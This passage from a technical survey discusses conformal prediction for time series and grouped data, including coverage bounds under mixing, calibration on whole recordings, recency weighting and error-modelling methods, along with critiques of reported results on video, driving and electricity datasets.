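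Barber and Pananjady's bound for this case is the minimum, over the gaps τ and τ*, of (τ + ατ* + L)/(n − τ* − L + 1) + 2β(τ) + 2β(τ*). In the video example with 10,000 calibration frames, the best τ* is about 180 and coverage falls by at most 1.8 points, compared with 1.6 for a separately trained model. Actually discarding the 180 frames recovers most of the difference. The gap matters more when the calibration set is short or the model overfits badly.

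### Series that never mix

Some very simple series are not mixing. Zhai and colleagues use the recursion Y_t = (Y_{t−1} + ε_t)/2, where each ε_t is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In binary, each step shifts the digits of Y one place to the right and inserts the random digit ε_t right after the point. For example, 0.1011 becomes either 0.01011 or 0.11011.

Each value in the series contains all earlier ones in its later digits, so anyone who knew Y₁₀₀ exactly could recover Y₁ by dropping the first 99 digits. Past and future are therefore never close to independent, even though the correlation between two values halves with every step between them. As a result, β(τ) stays at 1 for every gap τ, and the bounds based on β guarantee nothing about coverage.

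Those distant digits have almost no effect on whether a score exceeds a threshold. The functional dependence measure captures this. It treats the series as the output of a stream of independent random inputs, replaces one input by a fresh draw, and measures how much the series changes k steps later. For conformal prediction, the relevant change is whether the score crosses a threshold. Zhai and colleagues define θ_k as the square root of the probability of such a crossing, at the threshold where it is most likely, and Θ as the sum of θ_k over all k. If Θ is finite, the scores have a continuous distribution and n is large enough, then

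|coverage − (1 − α)| ≤ 2/n + 3(Θ²/(4n))^(1/3).

As before, the series must be stationary and the predictor must come from independent data. The result holds for every later test point.

The bound is weak because it is so general. For the binary recursion with scores |Y_t − 1/2|, Θ is at most 4.4. At α = 0.1, the theorem then requires at least about 39,000 calibration points, and even with a million, the bound allows a coverage error of five percentage points. A second bound shrinks with the square root of n, but it requires the next score to have a smooth distribution given the past. It doesn't apply to the recursion, where the next value can only be one of two numbers.

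Actual coverage was much better when Zhai and colleagues simulated the square of such a series. With 16 and 32 calibration points, they measured 89.6% and 88.8%, whereas exchangeable scores would give 94.1% and 90.9% because the threshold's rank is rounded. The loss fell from 4.5 to 2.1 points when n doubled, which looks closer to a 1/n rate than to a cube-root rate. With 4,096 points, coverage was 90.2%. Zhai and colleagues present their bounds as extending guarantees to a wider range of series, and note that the log n/n rate under fast β-mixing is better.

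### When the guarantee applies

The bounds based on β and Θ assume stationarity. Barber and Pananjady's version with the switch coefficient holds for any series, but a distribution shift between calibration and test data makes the coefficient large. Oliveira and colleagues extend theirs to drifting data by also subtracting the total variation distance between the distributions of the test point and a randomly chosen calibration point. If 5% of today's inputs are of a kind that never occurred during calibration, this term is at least five percentage points, and more data from the old period won't reduce it. Agent runs are rarely stationary even if nothing in the outside world changes. An agent typically begins by reading its task and ends by submitting a result, so step 1 and step 50 have different distributions.

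A numerical guarantee also requires a value for β, and engineers rarely have one. Oliveira and colleagues say that mixing is delicate to assess on real data. For their financial series, they relied on earlier findings that the autocorrelation of similar returns vanishes quickly. That does not prove mixing, because the correlations of the binary recursion also vanish quickly even though it is not mixing.

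Rare conditions are a bigger practical problem. Suppose a road camera is in fog 5% of the time, in spells that average 20,000 frames. The formula for two-state chains gives a β that starts at 0.095 or higher and hardly falls over several thousand frames, so with 10,000 calibration frames the upper bound on coverage loss is at least 19 percentage points. A team whose 10,000 frames were all recorded in clear weather would see only the short-range dependence. It might estimate β(τ) = exp(−τ/20) and report a maximum loss of 1.6 points.

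Marginal coverage is an average over the series that a team might have recorded, and the coverage from a single calibration set can differ more from that average when frames are dependent. In the video with scenes of 20 frames, 1,000 calibration frames have an effective sample size of only about 26, because long scenes contribute many frames but only one error each. Coverage on later scenes averages about 88.5%, but it varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about six points, compared with one point for independent frames. A team with one calibration set could easily get 80% coverage, which would be consistent with all the theorems above.

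## Calibrating on whole recordings instead of single frames

A team with many separate recordings can get a guarantee by treating each recording as a single data point, without knowing how fast the dependence within a recording fades. The classical theorem then requires only that the recordings be exchangeable, and the frames inside a recording may depend on one another in any way. The same approach works for patients with repeated measurements and for separate runs of an agent. The drawback is that the sample size becomes the number of recordings instead of the number of frames.

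### Splitting by recording

The guarantee holds for a new unit from the same source as the calibration units, so the unit must be whatever will be new when the system is in use. If 50 recordings come from five cars, the unit is the car if the system will run in other cars, but it can be the recording if the system will run in the same five. Ten successive images of one traffic sign count as one unit if the system will be used on new signs.

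The team then randomly assigns whole units to training, calibration and testing, and bases every choice about the model on the training units.

The simplest way to get a threshold is to draw one frame at random from each of the K calibration recordings and run split conformal prediction on the K scores. These frames are exchangeable with a random frame from a new recording, so the usual guarantee holds. Only one frame per recording needs a label. A team that can label 1,000 frames should label one in each of 1,000 recordings, if it has that many, instead of 100 in each of ten.

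If every frame already has a label, this method throws most of them away, and another random draw would give another threshold. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, propose hierarchical conformal prediction, which uses all frames but gives every recording the same total weight. Its threshold is

T = Q_{1−α}( Σ_k Σ_i δ(S_{k,i}) / ((K+1)·N_k) + δ(∞) / (K+1) ).

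Here N_k is the number of frames in recording k, S_{k,i} is the score of its i-th frame, and δ(s) is a unit of weight at the value s. Q_{1−α} is the smallest value such that at least a share 1−α of the total weight lies at or below it. We can compute it by giving each frame in recording k the weight 1/N_k and taking the weighted quantile at level (1−α)(K+1)/K. With 50 recordings and α = 0.1, that level is 91.8%.

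To see why this works, suppose we knew the scores in all K+1 recordings, including the new one. We give each recording a weight of 1/(K+1), split that weight equally among its frames, and find the 90% quantile of the weighted scores. A random frame from a randomly chosen recording scores at or below this quantile with probability at least 90%. Because the recordings are exchangeable, we can treat the test frame as one chosen this way. We don't know the new recording's scores, so the formula treats them as infinite, which can only raise the threshold.

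Coverage is therefore at least 1−α. If scores from different recordings are never equal, it is also at most 1−α+2/(K+1). Half of the 2/(K+1) term comes from the weight placed on an infinite score. The other half arises because a single score can carry a recording's entire weight, so the total can overshoot 1−α by that much.

### What the theorem assumes about frames and lengths

Lee and colleagues call their condition hierarchical exchangeability, which requires the recordings to be exchangeable with one another and the frames within each recording to be exchangeable given its length. Video frames in their natural order violate the second requirement. But the threshold doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so we can imagine shuffling them within each recording. The theorem then applies to a frame picked at random from a new recording.

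Calibrating on whole recordings also works for a model with memory. If the model reads the last 20 frames, each data point consists of a frame and the 20 before it. The coverage loss that Barber and Pananjady derive for memory in a single long series does not arise here.

The length of a recording may depend on its content. For example, drivers may stop recording early in fog. The theorem still holds, but the 90% is an average over recordings, which can differ from the share of all frames that are covered. Suppose half of all recordings are easy and have 100 frames, and the other half are hard and have 10,000. If the intervals cover every frame in the easy recordings and 80% of frames in the hard ones, the average per recording is 90%, but only 80.2% of all frames are covered. A team whose error limit is counted in frames would want to weight all frames equally, and the theorem doesn't apply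 to that weighting.

Weighting all frames equally can give a long recording too much influence. If one of 50 recordings ran for 50,000 frames and the others for 1,000 each, the long one would carry about half of the total weight and could largely determine the threshold.

### A random frame or the last frame

A guarantee for a random frame means that the sets cover, on average, at least 90% of the frames in a new recording, but not that they cover any particular frame 90% of the time. Suppose the distance error stays below the threshold for the first 900 frames of every recording and exceeds it in the last 100, because the car ahead comes so close that it no longer fits in the image. Coverage is then 90% for a random frame but zero for the last one, which may be the frame that matters for braking.

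The team can solve this by calibrating on the last frame of each recording. Because the recordings are exchangeable, these K scores are exchangeable with the last score of the new recording, however the frames within a recording depend on each other. The team can use another rule for picking one frame per recording, such as "the first frame in which the detector reports a pedestrian", if it chooses the rule beforehand and applies it to every recording. Picking each recording's worst frame gives a threshold for whole-run coverage.

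The frames people look at in use are rarely a random sample. If drivers check the distance display mainly in poor visibility, coverage on the frames they check can be far below 90%.

### Fifty recordings of 1,000 frames

Suppose a team has 50 independent calibration recordings of 1,000 frames each, and the distance error is constant within a recording but has a continuous distribution across recordings. Each recording has weight 1/51, so with α = 0.1 it takes 46 recordings to reach 90%, and the threshold is the 46th smallest of the 50 errors. Drawing one frame per recording gives the same threshold. Coverage on new recordings averages 46/51, or about 90.2%.

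Coverage varies from one calibration set to another, following a beta distribution with parameters 46 and 5. Its standard deviation is √(46 × 5 / (51² × 52)), or 4.1 percentage points. About 11% of calibration sets give less than 85% coverage, and 2% give less than 80%. With 50,000 independent frames, the standard deviation would be 0.13 points.

Running split conformal prediction on all 50,000 frames, ignoring which recording each came from, would give the same threshold here. That threshold is the 45,001st smallest score, which belongs to the 46th recording. Only the stated precision of the result would be wrong. With 15 recordings, the threshold would be wrong too. Pooling the frames picks the 14th smallest error, which gives an average coverage of 14/16, or 87.5%. Hierarchical conformal prediction picks the 15th, which gives 93.8%.

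Real errors also vary within a recording, so additional frames add some information. Let ρ be the correlation between misses in two frames of the same recording, and m the number of frames per recording. The effective sample size is Km / (1 + (m−1)ρ). With 50 recordings of 1,000 frames each and coverage near 90%, the approximate values are:

| Correlation ρ between misses | Effective sample size | Standard deviation of coverage, in points |
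|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 4,500 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 50,000 | 0.13 |

With one frame per recording, the standard deviation is about four points whatever ρ is, so weighting all frames helps when ρ is small. Longer recordings soon stop helping, though, because the effective sample size can't exceed K/ρ, which is 500 independent frames at ρ = 0.1. To halve the standard deviation, the team needs four times as many recordings.

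### When some labels from the new recording exist

A new patient often already has a few labelled measurements, say o of them, when prediction begins. Hierarchical conformal prediction has to ignore these measurements, but *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that uses them.

1. Keep the earlier patients with more than o measurements, and use the rest to train a general predictor.
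2. Pick one of the kept patients at random as a "donor". Treat the new patient as if they would eventually have as many measurements as the donor, and remove the donor from the calibration set.
3. Use the first o/2 measurements of each remaining patient, rounded down, to adapt the predictor to that patient, for example by moving it towards the patient's own average.
4. Compute the weighted quantile from the remaining measurements. The new patient's weight lies partly on the known scores and partly at infinity, for the measurements still to come.

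The donor makes the new patient's number of measurements comparable with the others, which restores the symmetry used in the proof. The set for the next measurement then has at least 1−α coverage.

The method makes stronger assumptions than hierarchical conformal prediction. The number of measurements must be unrelated to the patient's characteristics. If sicker patients had more visits, step 1 would put too many sick patients in the calibration set. Given the patient, the measurements must also be independent draws. Ten consecutive video frames violate this condition, since the eleventh frame resembles the tenth much more than it resembles the first. Ten frames drawn at random from a long recording nearly satisfy it, but then the guarantee applies to another random frame, not the next one.

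### How a random split of frames flatters the result

A random split of pooled frames measures coverage only on the recordings in the pool. If the team with 50 recordings splits its frames this way, almost every test frame has a near-duplicate in the calibration half. Measured coverage is about 90% if the threshold falls on the 45th smallest error and about 92% if it falls on the 46th. Repeating the split 100 times gives only these two numbers, but coverage on new recordings could still be 84%.

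The error is much larger if the training frames come from these recordings too. Suppose the distance error is the sum of two normally distributed parts. One is constant within a recording and has a standard deviation of 1 metre across recordings. The other varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. A flexible network can learn the constant part for each recording in its training set, perhaps by recognising the background. Only the frame-to-frame part then remains on held-out frames from those recordings, so calibration gives a threshold of 0.33 metres and the measured coverage is 90%. In a new recording, the error includes the constant part again, and the same interval covers the true distance about 25% of the time.

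Some driving studies split individual detections at random. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed-width and variable-width intervals for the corners of detected boxes. It uses 1,589 predictions on the KITTI driving dataset, with 100 random splits into 80% calibration and 20% evaluation data. Boxes from the same image can therefore end up in both the calibration and the evaluation data. This does little harm to the comparison, since both kinds of interval are tested on the same splits, but the measured coverage may not hold on new drives.

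### Single videos and evenly spaced views

Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, warn that exchangeability typically fails when the calibration set is a single video. To estimate the position and orientation of objects on a table, they chose a dataset that avoids this problem. Its creators divided the hemisphere of possible viewpoints into equally spaced pieces and took at most one image from each.

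Yang and Pavone conclude that the images are independent, but even spacing doesn't imply independence. If the calibration images were randomly selected from the full set, they would be exchangeable with the rest, whatever the spacing. The guarantee would then apply to further views of this table but not to other scenes.

With 200 calibration images, coverage on 1,214 test images generally stayed within five percentage points of the target. The test images included the 200 calibration images, whose coverage the threshold fixes at about 90%. This overlap pulls the measured coverage slightly towards the target. If coverage on the other images were 85%, overall coverage would be about 86%.

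In *CHAMP*, Zhang and Carlone (2024) repeat the warning about single videos. Their model reconstructs a person's movements in three dimensions, and they calibrate it on sequences from different videos instead of frames from one. This removes much of the dependence, but for a guarantee about new people the unit must be the person. On the Human3.6M dataset, the calibration sequences come from the training data, which show only five actors, too few for 90% coverage. The model was also trained on these actors, so its errors on them are probably smaller than its errors on new people. Zhang and Carlone report that the guarantee carried over to the test data, but those data show only two other actors, which is little evidence.

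They also argue that several evenly spaced cameras make the frames more independent. In Human3.6M, four synchronised cameras film the same movement. A posture that is difficult for the model may well cause errors in all four views, so the four videos should count as one unit.

### Finding events in video

The most detailed measurements come from temporal video grounding, the task of finding the interval of a video when a described event happens. *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (Mohamed, Khanbayov and colleagues, 2026) widens a model's predicted interval at both ends by a multiple of its length, calibrated so that the widened interval contains the whole event with the target probability. The paper splits three datasets by video, with 40% of the videos for calibration and 60% for testing.

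With the QD-DETR model and a 90% target, coverage was 90.0% on one dataset, 89.5% on another and 87.9% on the third, QVHighlights. Within QVHighlights, coverage was about 94% for short and medium-length events but only 75.2% for the longest third of events.

Mohamed and colleagues attribute the overall shortfall to the long events and the small calibration set. Poor coverage of long events can't explain it alone, because the calibration videos also contain long events and the threshold already reflects them. Chance is enough to explain the shortfall. The test used 625 calibration events from 190 videos and 925 test events from about 280. With samples of this size, the difference between measured coverage and the target has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points if all events are independent, and 2.8 points if the events in each video are either all covered or all missed. A shortfall of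 2.1 points is unremarkable in either case. A permutation test that kept each video's events together also found no significant difference between the calibration and test scores.

Marginal coverage permits failures like the 75.2%, and splitting by video does not prevent them. Nobody knows an event's true length at run time, so the researchers tried separate thresholds for short, medium and long predictions. Coverage in the worst of these groups was 84.4%.

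They also prove that for dependent events, coverage is at least 1−α−Δ. Here Δ is a sum of n total variation distances, one per calibration event, divided by n+1. Each distance measures how much the joint distribution changes when that calibration event is swapped with the test event. They leave open how large Δ is, and argue that for independent videos only calibration events from the test event's own video contribute. This overlooks the dependence between calibration events that share a video. In the example of 50 recordings, every calibration frame has the same error as 999 others, and swapping it with the test frame breaks that pattern. Δ is therefore almost 1 and the bound is useless, although coverage is 90.2%. Calibrating on whole recordings avoids this loss.

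Splitting by video doesn't guarantee coverage if the new videos differ in kind from the calibration videos. Mohamed and colleagues calibrated on Charades-STA, a dataset of mostly short videos, and tested on the longer videos of ActivityNet Captions. Coverage fell from 89.4% to 81.2% with margins set as a multiple of the predicted length, and from 90.2% to 71.3% with margins set in seconds. When they swapped the datasets, the intervals were too wide, and coverage was 97.9% and 100%, respectively. Separate thresholds for short and long videos reduced this excess, but they didn't help when the calibration data came from Charades-STA, because only two of the 1,500 calibration events were from videos in the longer group.

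### One event per video or all of them

In *CAPTURE*, Asgarov, Pyati and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of calibration unit affects coverage. Their method selects parts of a video that should contain a clip close enough to the event a user asks for. They draw one query at random from each calibration video and prove coverage for a random query about a new video. On QVHighlights, they treat all clips from the same source video as one video.

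With calibration on one query per video, the average success rate was never more than about 0.1 points below the target. With calibration on all queries, it was more than 0.2 points below the target in 22 of 72 settings. Part of this difference may come from weighting, because the evaluation weights every video equally, while pooling all queries gives more weight to videos with many queries. Hierarchical conformal prediction would correct the weights and still use every query.

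The difference is small because events in one video are much less alike than neighbouring frames. Mohamed and colleagues repeatedly calibrated on 20 random QVHighlights videos, with about 66 events in total, and coverage varied with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. By a rough estimate, it would be 3.5 points if the events were independent and 6.3 points if all events in a video had the same score. Consecutive frames are often closer to the second case, so these results don't show that pooling frames is equally harmless.

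A few recordings can be enough if wider sets are acceptable. When Asgarov and colleagues calibrated on only 13 QVHighlights videos for an 80% target, average success stayed above 80% for all six models, but for one model the share of the video that users had to watch rose from 18% to 23%.

However, 90% coverage requires at least nine calibration examples, and each example is now a whole recording, no matter how long. A factory camera or a weather station may supply only one recording.

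## Weighting, blocking and modelling the errors of one long series

Someone with a single long recording can run split conformal prediction unchanged and accept the loss of coverage described earlier. Alternative methods give recent errors more weight, rearrange the series in blocks, or fit a second model that predicts the next error from the last few. Many of these methods need the true answer soon after each prediction, which is available at a power company but usually not in a car.

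### Fixed weights that favour recent data

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, keep split conformal prediction but let some scores count for less than others.

1. Before looking at the data, give each calibration score S_i a weight w_i between 0 and 1. A common choice is 0.99^age, where the latest score has age 1.
2. Give the unknown test score a weight of 1 and treat it as infinite. Divide all weights by their total.
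3. Take as the threshold the smallest value for which the scores at or below it carry at least 1−α of the weight.

If every w_i is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. For any fixed weights,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w_i·d_i / (1 + Σ w_i).

As in the bound for video events, d_i is the total variation distance by which the joint distribution of the scores changes when S_i and the test score are swapped. The formula holds at every sample size and for any data. Exchangeable scores have d_i = 0, so weighting them does not reduce coverage. For other data, the user has to argue from outside knowledge that the weighted average of the d_i is small.

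Drift is the case the weights handle well. Suppose the data points are independent and their distribution moves by at most ε in total variation distance per step. With weights ρ^age, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1−ρ), which is two percentage points for ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001. If the distribution instead changed abruptly k steps ago, the loss is at most ρ^k, which for ρ = 0.99 is 37 points after 100 steps and five after 300.

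Giving older errors less weight reduces the effective sample size, which Barber and colleagues measure as (Σw)²/Σw², with the test score's weight of 1 included in both sums. For a long series with weights ρ^age and ρ = 0.99, the sums are 100 and 50.25, so the effective sample size is about 199, even if the series has a million errors. At ρ = 0.9 or below, the test score, which is set to infinity, carries more than 10% of the weight, so a 90% prediction set has to contain every possible answer.

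The figure of 199 also assumes independent errors. In the video from earlier, where scenes last 20 frames on average and the error is constant within a scene, the same weights leave the equivalent of only six independent errors. Coverage on later scenes would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of roughly 12 points, compared with six points for 1,000 equally weighted frames. If the series is dependent but doesn't drift, weighting discards information that was already scarce.

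The coverage formula also does badly under short-range dependence. Consider the earlier autoregressive series with multiplier γ, scaled so that every value has variance 1. Swapping the last value with one from the distant past puts it next to values unrelated to it. The difference between a value and γ times its predecessor normally has variance 1−γ², but at the swapped position the variance is close to 1+γ². For γ = 0.9 these are 0.19 and 1.81, and two normal distributions with these variances are 0.49 apart in total variation.

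If the scores are signed errors that follow this series, d_i is at least about 0.49 for all but the most recent of them, and the formula allows a coverage loss of more than 40 percentage points however long the series is. Barber and Pananjady's bound for plain split conformal prediction on the same series goes to zero as the calibration set grows, so the large gap comes from the swap argument and is a poor guide to the real loss. The gap disappears if the model captures the dependence, as in a regression example by Barber and colleagues where the inputs are strongly dependent but the errors are nearly exchangeable.

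The paper's main test on real data uses ELEC2, a set of half-hourly electricity records from two Australian states. It used full conformal prediction to build intervals for the power transferred between the states, with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage was 85.2% without weights and 89.0% when each record was weighted by 0.99^age, which made the intervals 7% wider. When the records were shuffled, the unweighted method covered 89.9%, so the order of the data had caused the shortfall. The paper attributes the shortfall to a distribution shift, a noisier period in the middle of the series.

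### Permuting blocks

Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu proposed in 2018 to permute whole stretches of a series, because a stretch keeps its internal dependence when it moves. Their original version retrains the model for every candidate answer, which is rarely feasible. Stocker and colleagues describe a split version that trains the model once:

1. Compute the scores on the calibration data.
2. For a candidate answer, compute its score and append it to the series.
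3. Cut the series into blocks of B points and rearrange the blocks.
4. In each arrangement, note which score lands in the last position. Keep the candidate if more than a share α of these scores are at least as large as its own.

The original version has exact finite-sample coverage if the blocks are exchangeable. The split version has approximate coverage, which becomes exact as the series grows if the dependence fades. The usual condition is strong mixing, which requires a past event and an event τ steps later to become nearly independent as τ grows: the largest difference between the probability that both happen and the product of their separate probabilities must go to zero. This is weaker than requiring β(τ) to go to zero.

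For a single next input, the split version amounts to ordinary split conformal prediction on every B-th score. Once the model is fixed, only the score in the last position matters, and only the last score of a block can land there. With α = 0.1, the procedure needs at least ten blocks, nine from the calibration data and one containing the test point. Blocks are more useful when the target is a run of values, such as the next 24 hourly values taken together.

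In simulations by Stocker and colleagues, a blocked method with B = 2 or 3 fell visibly short of 90% coverage on three stationary series. This is puzzling, because keeping every second or third of their 300 calibration scores still leaves at least 100, which is enough to keep coverage close to the target when dependence fades this quickly. The shortfall may come from their implementation, so it is weak evidence against blocking in general. Drift is a clearer danger, because a block from last year then no longer represents the present one.

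### Predicting the next error from past errors

If the last five errors were large, the next one probably will be too, and we can use this to set the prediction interval. Xu and Xie (2023) describe two of their methods in *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series*. The older one, EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals), keeps the distribution of the errors up to date but doesn't yet model them.

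1. Draw, say, 25 random samples with replacement from the past data and train a model on each.
2. For each past point, average the predictions of the models whose samples did not contain it, and record the signed error.
3. For a new input, average all the models. The interval runs from this prediction plus the α/2 quantile of the recorded errors to the prediction plus the 1−α/2 quantile.
4. When the true answer arrives, add the new error to the pool and drop the oldest.

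EnbPI needs no separate calibration set. Its guarantee is asymptotic and assumes that the answer is a fixed function of the input plus stationary noise whose dependence fades with distance in time, and that the model converges to this function. Its intervals are also as wide after a calm hour as after a stormy one until the pool of past errors has changed, so coverage given the recent past can be far from the target.

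SPCI (sequential predictive conformal inference) replaces the pooled quantiles with predicted ones:

1. Collect the signed errors of the model on past data.
2. Turn them into training examples, each with w consecutive errors as the input and the following error as the output.
3. Fit a quantile random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that estimates the quantiles of the output given the input.
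4. Feed in the latest w errors. Among all pairs of predicted quantiles that enclose a probability of 1−α, choose the pair closest together and add both to the prediction.
5. When the true answer arrives, replace the oldest error with the new one and refit the forest.

Xu and Xie prove that coverage given the recent past converges to 1−α as the number of errors grows. Instead of exchangeability, they assume that the dependence between errors is the same at all times and weakens as they get further apart in time, that the conditional distribution of the errors is smooth, and that no single past error has too much weight in the forest's estimate. A finite-sample guarantee holds only when the data are exchangeable and the method uses plain empirical quantiles, which makes it split conformal prediction.

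Lee, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction*, replace the forest with a weighted quantile. Their method compares the latest w errors with every earlier stretch of w errors, and gives more weight to the error that followed a stretch the more closely that stretch matches. A bandwidth h sets how close a match has to be, and a further adjustment to the weights reduces bias. They again assume that the errors are stationary, here with strong mixing at a minimum speed, and that the conditional distribution is smooth.

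The guarantee is again asymptotic, and the expression for the coverage error shows when it fails. One term shrinks like 1/√(n·h^w), where n is the number of stretches, so the amount of data needed grows exponentially with w. For example, if the errors were independent and each had to match to within a tenth of their range, only about 1 in 1,000 stretches of three errors would match. Another term is twice the largest single weight. When no past stretch resembles the current one, one or two stretches carry nearly all the weight, and the theorem gives no useful bound on the coverage error.

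The most recent method handles several outcomes at once, such as wind speeds at several sites. In *Flow-based Conformal Prediction for Multi-dimensional Time Series*, Lee, Xu and Xie (2026) learn the shape of the prediction set with a flow, an invertible transformation that turns random noise into realistic prediction errors.

1. An encoder network summarises the latest inputs and errors.
2. In training, draw a normal noise vector and a number t between 0 and 1, and mix the noise with a past error in the proportions 1−t and t. A second network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the error, given the mixture, t and the summary.
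3. At prediction time, take the ball around the origin that contains a share 1−α of the noise distribution. For two outcomes and 90% coverage, its radius is 2.15 standard deviations.
4. Following the learned directions from noise to error turns the ball into a set of errors. Add the point prediction to get the prediction set.

The set can have almost any connected shape, where earlier methods produced boxes or ellipsoids. The paper claims exact finite-sample marginal coverage and a bound on conditional coverage. But the radius in step 3 comes from the normal distribution, whereas split conformal prediction would compute it from held-out errors. The accuracy of the coverage therefore depends on how well the two networks have learned the true distribution of the errors. Lee and colleagues could restore a check on the networks by computing the radius from later errors not used to train them.

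SPCI and the kernel method lack two safeguards of split conformal prediction. They give no weight to an infinite score, so they return a finite interval even when only a few past errors are relevant. They also pick the narrowest of many estimated intervals, which favours intervals that are too narrow by chance.

Suppose the camera system were given its true error after every frame of the video with constant errors in each scene. The next frame has a 95% chance of belonging to the same scene and therefore having the same error. An error model would learn this and shrink the interval almost to a point. Coverage would be about 95% whatever the last error was, above the 90% target. But the misses would fall on the first frame of each new scene, perhaps just as another car cuts in.

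### Recalibrating on a rolling window

Many forecasters recompute the threshold from their latest errors. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, analyses this practice and asks how many errors to use.

1. At each past time t, fit the model to the data up to t, forecast h steps ahead, and record the absolute error once the answer is in.
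2. Take the m latest errors and compute their 1−α quantile.
3. Fit the model to all the data, forecast, and add and subtract that quantile.

When forecasting h steps ahead, with h greater than one, the latest usable error is from the forecast made h steps ago. The published pseudocode starts with the forecast made one step ago, whose error isn't known yet.

The analysis assumes strong mixing, a well-behaved density near the threshold, and an error distribution that moves by at most L·k/T over k steps in a series of length T. Apart from smaller terms, the coverage error is then at most

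C·√((1/4 + 8A)/m) + L·m/T,

where A adds up the strong mixing coefficients over all gaps, and C depends on the density. A longer window reduces the first term and raises the second. The best m grows like T^(2/3), and the error then shrinks like T^(−1/3). Eight times as much data allows a window four times as long and halves the error.

Two steps in the theory need repair. The bound on the first term assumes that the test error is independent of the threshold, although the test error most resembles the latest errors in the window. This probably matters little when the window is long and the dependence fades quickly. Halkiewicz also claims that no method can beat the T^(−1/3) rate. This can't be right as stated, because a method that returns every possible answer with probability 90% and none otherwise has exactly 90% coverage. A valid lower bound would also have to restrict the size of the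 prediction sets.

The experiments use six real series and the Winkler score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty for each miss, proportional to how far the outcome falls outside the interval. Rolling windows scored better than the full error history in 31 of 36 comparisons, with a median improvement of 12.3% in those 31. The exceptions were one-step forecasts of slowly drifting economic series, for which old errors are still useful. Intervals for unemployment 22 steps ahead covered only about 81% of outcomes.

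The T^(2/3) rule is little help in choosing a window. For electricity load, the best window was 4.6 times T^(2/3). For three financial series it was 17 errors, which was one-twentieth of T^(2/3) and the shortest window on the grid. This algorithm takes the 16th smallest of 17 errors as the 90% quantile, which would give coverage of 16/18, or 88.9%, if the errors were exchangeable. Measured coverage was between 88.3% and 89.0%, so rounding explains most of the shortfall from 90%. The "n+1" correction would pick the largest of the 17 errors and raise the coverage for exchangeable errors to 94.4%.

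### Leaving out a window instead of a point

When a series is short, setting aside half of it for calibration makes the model noticeably worse. The jackknife avoids this by training the model once for each point, leaving that point out and recording the error on it. *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) shows that the jackknife can fail even on a series with almost no memory.

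The series is built from independent noise vectors ω₁, ω₂, ..., each with d components of variance 1. The input at time i is ω_{i−1} + ω_i, and the model must predict the next input, ω_i + ω_{i+1}. It finds the two most similar inputs in its training data and averages the inputs that followed them. With 200 training points, the jackknife's coverage dropped far below the 90% target as d grew.

When d is large, the inputs most similar to input k are its predecessor and successor, because each shares a noise vector with it. If the jackknife leaves out only point k, the model averages the answers of these two, and its error has variance 1 in each component. The test point has no successor in the training data, so its second neighbour is an unrelated input and the error variance is 2. The threshold is therefore too small by a factor of about √2, and in high dimensions almost every true answer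 lies outside the set.

Leave-a-window-out makes the calibration points resemble the test point:

1. For each k, train the model on all points except k and the τ points after it.
2. Record the model's error on point k.
3. Train the model on all n points, and use the 1−α quantile of the recorded errors as the threshold.

Points before k stay in the training data because the points before the test point are also there. In the example, τ = 1 is enough, since removing the successor raises the calibration variance to 2. For split conformal prediction, the same calculation gives an error variance of 3, because its model is not trained on the point just before the test input, and the radius is therefore about 22% larger. In the experiment, coverage was close to 90%, like that of split conformal prediction, but the sets were smaller.

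Jiang and colleagues prove finite-sample coverage bounds under two conditions. Training must be stable, meaning that removing a window hardly changes the predictions. The series must also be close to part of a longer one whose distribution stays the same when its end is moved to its beginning. The user has to choose τ at least as long as the dependence lasts. The user also has to train the model n+1 times, which rules out large neural networks.

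EnbPI can have the same problem as the jackknife. A random sample that leaves out one point still contains the next one about 63% of the time, so the first recorded errors can be too small. Errors from live predictions gradually replace them.

### Coverage and width on shared datasets

Two of these papers test their methods on the same three series: ELEC2, one week of wind speeds at 15-minute intervals, and a year of hourly solar radiation in Atlanta. Each entry gives coverage and average interval width for a 90% target.

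| Method | Who ran it | Electricity | Wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split conformal | Lee and colleagues, 2025 | 87%, 0.30 | 86%, 8.20 | 89%, 142.0 |
| Fixed weights | Xu and Xie, 2023 | 90%, 0.45 | 96%, 6.68 | 90%, 102.8 |
| EnbPI | Xu and Xie, 2023 | 91%, 0.32 | 93%, 6.38 | 88%, 49.0 |
| EnbPI | Lee and colleagues, 2025 | 93%, 0.36 | 92%, 5.25 | 87%, 106.0 |
| SPCI | Xu and Xie, 2023 | 93%, 0.22 | 95%, 2.65 | 91%, 47.6 |
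| SPCI | Lee and colleagues, 2025 | 90%, 0.29 | 94%, 2.61 | 92%, 84.2 |
| Kernel weights | Lee and colleagues, 2025 | 90%, 0.22 | 91%, 2.41 | 90%, 48.8 |

Both teams were testing their own new method, and Chen Xu and Yao Xie belong to both teams. In the 2025 comparison, kernel weights gave intervals of width 48.8 on solar data, while SPCI's were 84.2 wide. But in the 2023 comparison SPCI's width was 47.6, slightly narrower than the kernel method's 48.8. The papers use different underlying models and data splits, and on this series those differences matter as much as the choice of conformal method.

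The wind results come from very little data. One week has 672 readings, and the 2025 comparison tested on a fifth of them, about 134. Even with independent misses, coverage over 134 points has a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, so a method with true coverage of 90% could easily score 86%. The standard deviations the papers report come from repeated trials on the same series and don't include this variation.

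### Is plain split conformal good enough?

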